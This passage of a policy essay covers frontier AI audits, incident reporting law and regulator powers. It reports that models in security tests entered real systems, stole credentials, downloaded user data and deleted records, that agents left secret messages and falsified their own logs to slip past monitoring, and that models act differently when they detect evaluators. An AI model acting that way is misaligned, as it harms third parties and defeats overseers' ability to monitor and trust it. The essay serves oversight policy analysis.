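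The auditor should see both the redacted and unredacted versions of every report, so that it can tell the public whether the redacted passages change the conclusion. Anthropic supplied both for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Companies reasonably worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Model weights and security plans can stay on the developer's premises, and the auditor can work there.

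The law must then define the auditor's opinion, and there are three main possibilities:

- *Compliance*: the developer did what the law and its framework require.
- *Fair presentation*: the developer's public statements give an accurate picture of what it knows.
- *Adequacy*: the remaining risk is acceptable.

The public most wants to know whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, but an auditor can judge that only against a public standard, and none exists for most severe risks. An auditor needs no safety standard to judge whether a developer's report fairly presents what the company knows, only access to that information. An opinion on fair presentation is the most useful one a legislature could require today, and METR's review of an Anthropic report shows the kinds of problems such an audit can catch.

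### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR what it called employee-like access to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to prepare for dangerous abilities. METR worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing and headcount, and held about fifteen interviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team had company equipment and desks.

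Anthropic could decline individual requests for access, and METR neither asked for nor received hands-on use of the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose when something had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. These terms were better than those for a lighter review that METR published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing.

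METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark evidence was an index that combines many test results.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
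| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other causes more important in late 2025. Employees reported a much larger speedup in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

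METR then compared what it had learned with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's public statement that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". It also said there that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators.

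The figure was 1.97, so the public report was correct to say it was less than 2, and an auditor who checked only whether the sentence was true would have passed it. But a reader of the report could not have told whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even a small understatement mattered because the threshold was so close.

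The public has to take most of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

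### What a legal right of access would have changed

The largest difference would have been in timing. A regulator entitled to the unredacted risk report could have read the private estimate in August, about twelve weeks before everyone else learned of it on 5 November. If research really is moving at twice its old speed, it advanced as far in those twelve weeks as it used to in nearly six months.

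A right of access would also have covered other companies. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and METR could not tell why. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Internal records from OpenAI and Google might have helped settle this, but METR had no power to demand them. Currently, a careful company that opens its files risks bad press that a secretive competitor avoids.

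The redactions are a separate matter. A right to see evidence does not include a right to publish it, and Anthropic's argument about helping competitors has some force, since publishing a faster way to train models could worsen the very problem METR was studying. The statute could send the full report to the regulator and make the company justify each redaction there. An invented clause might read:

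> An auditor may inspect any record, interview any employee without a manager present, and test any model that the developer uses. The developer must give the regulator the auditor's full report and a reason for each passage it wants to withhold from the public.

Legal compulsion also has a drawback. Anthropic cooperated more than METR had expected, and its researchers explained what the numbers meant. Employees who answer under a statutory duty may bring a lawyer and explain less. No power of access would have narrowed the range of 1.1 to 2.9, which came from honest disagreement about how to analyse the same scores.

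### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Two pending federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies the government approves to assess developers against set criteria. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

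One argument for private verifiers is that they can hire specialists at industry salaries and each focus on a particular field, such as biology or network security. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. He wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition rewards speed and low prices, but it can also reward leniency, since a developer will prefer the verifier that asks fewer questions.

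Real-world outcomes are a weak guard against this when the outcome in question is a rare disaster. Suppose a lax verifier overlooks a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. The probability that nothing happens for ten years is

0.98^10 = 0.82,

so the verifier will most likely enjoy a decade of good reviews. The market is also tiny. With about five frontier developers and three verifiers, losing one client could cost a firm half its income or all of it. Assignment by the regulator would fix much of this, but then little is left of the competition.

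Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business. They can use classified information and compare what they see at different companies without passing secrets between competitors. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with roughly five laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It warns that a mandatory check would constrain developers only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to carry it out. Government evaluators are also exposed to politics, because a government that favors one developer over another can pressure them.

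Cost is less of an obstacle than it sounds. METR's assessment took about 2.5 people for 11 weeks, or 27.5 staff-weeks. Doing the same at five companies every quarter would take

27.5 × 5 × 4 = 550 staff-weeks a year,

which is 12 people working 46 weeks each. That covers one question, and ten questions of similar difficulty would need 120 people. The salaries are trivial beside what developers spend on a training run. Finding 120 people who could do the work, and who would accept a civil service salary, is much harder.

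With the present number of developers, government evaluators should probably test models and read the unredacted evidence, while registered private firms assigned by the regulator audit governance and record-keeping. Large audit firms already do work similar to governance audits. A country without its own testing institute may have to start by using private verifiers for everything, or use results from a foreign institute.

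### Auditing methods that lag behind the models

Many experts doubt that anyone can yet audit frontier AI developers properly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. The companies that signed the White House accord are nonetheless due to hire auditors by 31 December. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and few could assemble such a team.

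Auditors who work inside a company also risk growing too close to its staff. Chiodo expects those who join the Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise their new friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". The risk applies equally to government and private evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors at power plants on after at most seven years. An AI regulator could rotate its staff far more often, but they would then leave each company just as they were learning how it works.

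The models themselves are the hardest part to check, because they can behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. In August researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave frontier models the same task from different users and found that their behaviour changed. The effects were small on average, but models answered supposed AI laboratory employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes showed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says the field does not really know how to solve this. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect an observer. Steinhardt replies that such samples cannot reveal new problems before they happen.

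One answer is that much of an audit requires no new science. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. METR, for example, noticed that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California's evaluation ecosystem is too weak and treat this as a reason to build it. A legal duty would help by creating demand for auditors, which would lead more people to train as one.

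Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes a more fundamental objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control lack evidence and are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, test them inside the companies and publish as much as they can, so that other scientists can judge the work and weed out evaluators who are too friendly. Competitors would also learn from the published details, which companies find legally and socially difficult to share in private.

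Cotra's argument about loss of control is largely right, but it weakens the case for certificates more than the case for access. A legislature can already require a formal opinion on governance, security and the accuracy of public statements. For loss of control, it can require an investigation and its publication, and wait to require a pass or fail verdict until a method exists that could support one.

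## Setting up incident reporting

Even with a yearly audit, a regulator could wait months to learn of a serious failure. Australia therefore plans to require developers to notify the government rapidly of significant incidents. Its drafters still have to define "significant", decide when the notification period begins, and make sure that someone competent reads the notices. They can test their wording against incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into several organisations' systems.

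### What counts as an incident

A legal definition of an incident can depend on how much harm followed or on what the model did. California's SB 53 mostly defines incidents by harm, while the EU code combines both criteria.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The same kinds of event | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law |
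| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The state office that oversees frontier developers | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

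The New York starting point comes from Governor Hochul's signing memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The EU deadlines apply only to the first report. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. They must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that has not signed the code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act itself.

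The Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that a breach with little lasting damage doesn't count. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act did require a report of OpenAI's most prominent incident but may not require one next time.

California's reporting rules cover incidents involving a developer's internal use of its models, and reports must state whether an incident involved such use. But the incident must still meet the harm test, and a model that breaks into a company's database rarely injures anyone. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, but the definition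 also excludes incidents that most people would expect a government to hear about.

Near misses mostly fall outside all three regimes. In July 2026 OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sealed test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The incident apparently harmed nobody. The EU code calls for near-miss data only in the later reports on a serious incident.

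A 1974 plane crash shows why incident reporting should include near misses. In December of that year, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Soon afterwards, the US government set up a national system for reporting near misses.

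A legislator can treat the two kinds of event differently, with a fast report for a break-in and a monthly summary of near misses. An invented clause for the fast report might read:

> A developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that a frontier model under its control, including a model in training or testing, has entered another person's computer system without permission.

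The clause has no harm test, so nobody has to estimate the damage before reporting. It covers only models under the developer's control, because criminals also use released models to hack and reporting every attempt would overwhelm the regulator. A harm threshold makes more sense for misuse by customers.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's four incidents show how much the wording matters. In each, a Claude model was taking a security test in which it had to break into a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model entered real systems.

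Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials stolen from a security company to go further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it identified the target as real. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

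Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic found suspicious records that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

| Regime | Did the incidents qualify? | Deadline for the first three | Who had to be told |
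|---|---|---|---|
| California | Almost certainly not | None; 8 August if they had qualified | Nobody |
| New York | No, since the Act was not in force, and its definition would probably have excluded them anyway | None; 27 July if the Act had applied and they had qualified | Nobody |
| EU | Probably, as serious cybersecurity breaches, unless the exemption for research applies | 28 or 29 July | The AI Office, and perhaps national authorities |

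No one has reported a death or injury, and nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion, so the remaining ground for reporting under California's SB 53 is deception of the developer. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers all four models, because Anthropic has not said which of them exceed the Act's compute threshold.

OpenAI's incident is a harder case. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, which KQED explains partly by an exclusion for safety evaluations. But in the California Legislature's text, the exclusion applies only to deception, and only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its models' hacking, not whether they would deceive the company. According to Mission Local, outside investigators found that the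 agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks much like deceiving a developer to get round its monitoring. California could still say that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, but that would depend on the meaning of "materially", which the Act does not explain.

Anthropic has signed the EU's code, which covers incidents across a model's whole life. A five-day reporting deadline counted from 23 or 24 July fell on 28 or 29 July. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before going public, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic went public on 30 July, but nobody has published the date of its notice to the Commission, so the notice could have met the deadline or missed it.

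Anthropic found the records of the fourth incident in August, after missing them in its first search, but has not said what day it recognised the incident. If it did so by 31 August, the five days ended by 5 September, four days before the public heard. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office heard sooner.

The legal dispute concerns the AI Act's exemption for research before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' view that the exemption covers both companies' tests. The counterargument is that letting a model loose during a test shows that the company failed to assess risk properly, a duty that matters most before release. Anthropic had also released some of the models by the time it found the incidents, which further complicates the dispute. A national law avoids this dispute if its duties begin with training.

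### When the clock starts

The length of the reporting deadline mattered much less here than when it started to run. The January incident went unrecognised for about seven months. A 15-day limit and a 72-hour limit both start from discovery, so neither would have led anyone to discover it sooner.

New York's wording gives companies another way to delay reporting. The 72 hours begin only when a company decides that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, so a company whose engineers find a suspicious log on Monday can spend three weeks deciding whether it amounts to one. Under the version of the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours also began when a developer learned facts that gave it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which is much harder to postpone. The EU code similarly covers incidents that a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood".

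Reporting rules only work if developers look for incidents. Anthropic admits that it could have found the problem sooner by reviewing its test records more closely. The bill should therefore require monitoring as well as reporting, for example by making developers check the records of any agent with possible internet access within seven days. It should also count a contractor's knowledge as the developer's own, since a contractor built the environments in all four of Anthropic's cases and could otherwise withhold a discovery without triggering the reporting deadline.

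Short deadlines mean that early reports are often wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, blaming the test setup more than the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. It explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. It also reported more harm than it had in July, adding that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

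Anthropic was right to publish early and to correct itself. But SB 53 permits, and does not require, a developer to amend its report when it learns more. The EU's duty to send updates is better, because a regulator with only the July version would have misunderstood the case.

### What the Commission still had to ask

The European Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests by mid-October.

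In November, the Commission asked more questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The first two questions suggest that reporting had not fully worked. Under the code, a first report gives the dates, the harm, the people or groups affected and the chain of events. A regulator with complete reports from July and monthly updates since then would hardly need to ask in November how many incidents there were. The early notices alerted officials and put them in contact with both companies within days, but they seem to have been much less useful as a record of the incidents.

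On a more charitable reading, an official might sensibly ask for a full count in writing even from a company that had reported everything on time, because the facts kept changing and a false answer to a formal request carries its own fine. There was a fourth Anthropic incident in September and, according to Mission Local, a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to a hijacked German website in May. The Commission has not published the companies' original notices, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right.

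By 6 December the EU was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

### Reading the reports and passing them on

An incident report is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to the wrong inbox, where no one noticed it. The law should name one reporting channel that staff watch at all hours and require the recipient to acknowledge each report.

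Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" developers' reports and "may review" those from the public, with no deadline for either. A report need only include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. An officer could not tell from these whether an attack was still going on.

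Suppose the developer of the hacking model reports on a Friday evening that an agent left its test network and entered a hospital supplier's systems. The duty officer's first call should establish whether the agent is still running, what it took, and whether the supplier knows. If the agent took passwords, the supplier has to change them that night. By Saturday the officer should ask who else could have the same problem, starting with other developers that use the same testing contractor. Whether the developer broke the law can wait until Monday, and preferably different staff should handle it, so that engineers talk freely on the Friday call.

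Passing on the warning may be the most valuable of these steps. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI had published one. SB 53 lets officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other developers, foreign governments or the victim. A bill should require the developer to tell the victim directly and allow the regulator to warn anyone at risk, naming the company only if necessary.

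Reports can also come from the organizations affected by an incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own test. If Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to a regulator straight away, officials could have asked each frontier developer whether one of its agents was responsible.

How much of an incident report is disclosed should depend on who will read it. A full report may describe an unrepaired weakness or identify a victim, so SB 53 reasonably exempts it from public records law. The state must instead publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027. Anonymity is hard to maintain with only about five frontier developers, and public information suggests there may be no reports to count. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was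 complying with the Act. A short public notice of each confirmed incident, delayed until the victim is safe, would be more informative than an annual total of zero.

### Too many reports or too few

Companies that fear being fined for failing to report an incident may report everything. The EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018 with a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious breaches. By September, the UK's regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third concerned breaches that did not need reporting.

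AI developers could do far worse, because their agents produce so many records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for possible internet access, and a closer check turned up the same four incidents and nothing as severe. That is one incident for every

9,200,000 / 4 = 2,300,000

flagged transcripts. A law that required a report of every sign of unexpected internet access would have produced millions of reports and hidden the four that mattered. The developer should do the filtering, and an auditor should check the filter.

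Duplicate reports waste time as well. In the EU, an AI incident may also fall under rules on network security, financial services or personal data. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), which discusses draft guidelines for high-risk systems, notes that the Commission wants to avoid double reporting. A single form sent to every authority concerned would prevent most of the duplication.

So far, though, the evidence suggests that companies report too few incidents. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other companies' silence did not mean they had had none. Within weeks, an incident at Meta became public. A regulator that receives a few hundred unnecessary reports can publish examples of what to leave out, but it has no comparable remedy for incidents it never hears about.

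### Whether fines discourage disclosure

A company that reports an incident invites bad press and an investigation. Suppose that these cost it $5 million, and that an incident it keeps quiet has a 10% chance of coming out anyway. SB 53's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million. Hiding the incident then costs, on average,

0.1 × ($5 million + $1 million) = $600,000,

against $5 million for reporting it. On these invented figures the fine would have to exceed $45 million before honesty became the cheaper course. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is also far too low. The EU's 3% of yearly sales, which comes to $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion, is more than enough.

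Raising the fine is only one way to encourage reporting. If whistleblowers, auditors and victims raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough. The state can also reduce the penalties for those who report, as it does in aviation. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension for it. NASA runs the system and removes the names, because pilots would hesitate to confess to the regulator that licenses them. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents separately.

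There are too few AI developers to keep their reports anonymous, and a company can weigh the consequences of reporting much more coldly than a pilot, who could die if the problem recurs. Aviation's approach to reporting therefore suits individual engineers better than their employers. Employers may hide incidents even when the law requires disclosure. In 2016, Uber paid hackers $100,000 and concealed the theft of data on 57 million people, although breach notification laws already applied. It later paid US states $148 million, and a court convicted its former security chief over the cover-up.

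*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says the Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission's handling of OpenAI and Anthropic is the first real test. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, and both may now face formal investigations. If the Commission fines them for weak containment and gives no credit for the notice, other companies' lawyers will conclude that there is no benefit in reporting early. If it does not penalize them at all, companies will be able to use prompt notice as an easy substitute for securing their test environments.

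A statute can set in advance how reporting affects penalties. It could cut the fine for the underlying failure by, say, half if the developer reports on time and keeps its report up to date, with no reduction if the developer ignored a known danger. Concealing an incident would carry a separate fine tied to revenue, and victims could still sue whether or not the developer reported.

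## Giving public bodies the work and the powers

Reporting an AI incident to the government achieves little unless a public body has staff who understand the report and the power to act on it. When the European Commission found OpenAI's and Anthropic's first documents on their 2026 incidents insufficient, it could demand more and fine either company for a false answer. California's SB 53 does not give the office that receives incident reports the power to order an investigation or a repair. A legislator has to choose the body, fund it, and decide what it may do to a company that refuses to cooperate.

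### Four places to put the work

| Arrangement | Example | Legal basis | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agency | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | The attorney general, in court |
| New office in an existing regulator | The frontier AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | The attorney general, in court; the department can write rules |
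| Dedicated regulator | The EU's AI Office | A Commission decision of January 2024 and the AI Act | The Commission |
| Institute without enforcement powers | The UK's AI Security Institute; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No statute of its own | Nobody |

California's choice was quick and cheap. The Office of Emergency Services already ran a round-the-clock warning centre for fires and earthquakes, so someone is there to receive a report at any hour, though that person may never have seen an AI agent's logs. The attorney general can sue a developer, but only after a suspected breach, and will probably have to hire experts to explain the technology to a judge.

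New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, so it knows how to examine reluctant companies, and it has enforced cybersecurity rules on financial firms since 2017. It also charges those firms for the cost of supervising them, and an AI office funded the same way would not have to compete for money in the state budget every year. But when a bank is failing, the department will deal with that before AI.

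The EU's AI Office has both engineers and lawyers. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, though many worked on research funding or promoting AI. It is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, so the commissioners who decide on a fine against an American developer also negotiate trade with the US government.

The UK institute is part of a government department. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI is a division of the standards institute NIST. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* traces it to a 2023 executive order, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Congress allotted it up to $10 million in 2024. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced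 by House Science* (2026). Another House draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

Those sums buy very different institutions. Investigating ten questions a quarter at five companies, as thoroughly as METR investigated one at Anthropic, would take about 120 people. At an assumed cost of $500,000 each, including equipment, that comes to

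120 × $500,000 = $60 million a year.

The larger budget would cover this and leave $40 million for computing, while $10 million would pay for 20 people and no computing.

### Splitting testing from enforcement

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers can talk more openly to investigators who cannot punish their employer, and the board is free to criticise the FAA. An AI security institute without enforcement powers gets similar benefits. Researchers may also prefer to work at such an institute, and foreign institutes may share results with it more readily than with a prosecutor.

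The safety board can subpoena records and take custody of the wreckage, while the UK institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. The comparison supports separating testers from enforcers only if the testers have a legal right to access the models they test.

A split also means that the institute has to pass its findings to the enforcer, and this can go wrong. Suppose the institute finds that the imaginary hacking model can break into a company's network without help. If the institute promised the developer confidentiality, the enforcer may not hear of the finding. If it does hear, it may have to repeat the test, because the developer's lawyers will ask exactly which version was tested, and a research team might not have recorded that. A statute can deal with both problems by requiring testers to keep records fit for a court and to report any finding above a set level of danger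 to the enforcer within a day.

The EU avoids the handover by keeping testing and enforcement in one body, but its conversations with developers are more guarded as a result. A single body is probably better for a small country with perhaps a dozen qualified people.

Combining regulation and promotion in the same body is worse. The US Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil drilling and policed its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the Interior Department broke up the service. The three main federal AI bills of late 2026 would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. The practical argument for Commerce is that it already houses CAISI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead put testing in the Energy Department, and a bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland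 Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

### Powers in rising order

The table sets out who holds which powers over frontier models in December 2026. New York's start in January 2027.

| Power | European Commission | California and New York | US federal government | UK AI Security Institute |
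|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Developers owe fixed reports; the attorneys general can subpoena | By agreement | By agreement |
| Test a model | Yes, itself or through outside experts | No | By agreement | By agreement |
| Order corrections | Yes | No express power | No | No |
| Block release | Can restrict a model, but runs no approval system | No | Informal requests and export licences | No |
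| Remove from the market | Yes | No | No express power | No |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York | None under a frontier AI law | No |
| Impose liability | Courts, under product liability law | Courts, under general state law | Courts, mostly under state law | Courts, under general law |

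In Europe, an official who suspected the hacking model of breaking into a supplier's system would start by asking for the logs. If the developer's answers were not enough to tell whether it had complied, the Commission could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It could then tell the developer to correct the breach or, if an evaluation had raised serious concern about systemic risk, to add safeguards. It could also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act's term for these demands is "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

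As of early December, the Commission has publicly used only its power to demand information. Uuk describes an open letter to the European Council in which The Future Society and other groups urge EU leaders to make sure the Commission also uses its other powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The groups also object that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want officials to be able to verify details such as how much computing a developer used.

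California has almost no powers it can use between receiving a report and going to court. This is a bigger weakness than the size of its fines, because most problems call for an intermediate response. An order to disconnect an agent from the internet until the developer installs proper monitoring could protect other companies the same day, while a lawsuit over the same failure might end in a fine two years later. Intermediate powers, such as testing models, also make the stronger ones usable, since a regulator that has never tested a model will struggle to persuade a judge that it is too dangerous to sell.

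### What a fine costs a developer

For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum for one violation is

$1 million / $10 billion = 0.01%

of a year's revenue, which the company takes in about every 53 minutes. The EU's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3%, or $300 million, which is 11 days' revenue. (The 7% that often appears in summaries of the AI Act applies to banned uses of AI.) The alternative ceiling of €15 million matters for a laboratory that lives on investors' money. If it had sales of only $20 million, 3% would come to $600,000.

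Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the maximum penalty per violation per day would be $1 million for breaching ordinary duties and $10 million for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Maximum for one violation | Amount | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.01% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.03% |
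| FRONTIER Act (July), ordinary duty, 30 days | $30 million | 0.3% |
| FRONTIER Act (July), emergency order, 30 days | $300 million | 3% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% |

The daily penalty rate makes the July text much tougher than it looks beside California's law. An ordinary breach lasting a year could cost this company $365 million, which is more than the maximum EU penalty it could face.

Whether any of these fines deters a company depends on what it gains from the breach and how likely it is to get caught. In an invented case, a developer could skip four weeks of testing and earn an extra $80 million from the earlier launch. If the regulator has a 25% chance of finding out, the expected fine is

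0.25 × $1 million = $250,000

in California and

0.25 × $300 million = $75 million

in the EU. Skipping the tests pays in both places. In California it would pay even if discovery were certain, while in the EU a 27% chance of discovery would be enough to make it a bad bet. A few more inspectors could therefore matter as much to the EU as a higher fine, but no number of inspectors would make California's fine sufficient on these figures.

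Removal from the market can cost far more than a fine. If all of the developer's revenue depended on one model, 60 days without it would cost

60/365 × $10 billion = $1.6 billion.

A regulator will hesitate to withdraw a model over a missing document because hospitals and banks may be using it, and the company knows this. The threat of withdrawal is therefore believable only for serious dangers, and everyday breaches still need a fine large enough for the company to notice.

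### Making developers pay for harm

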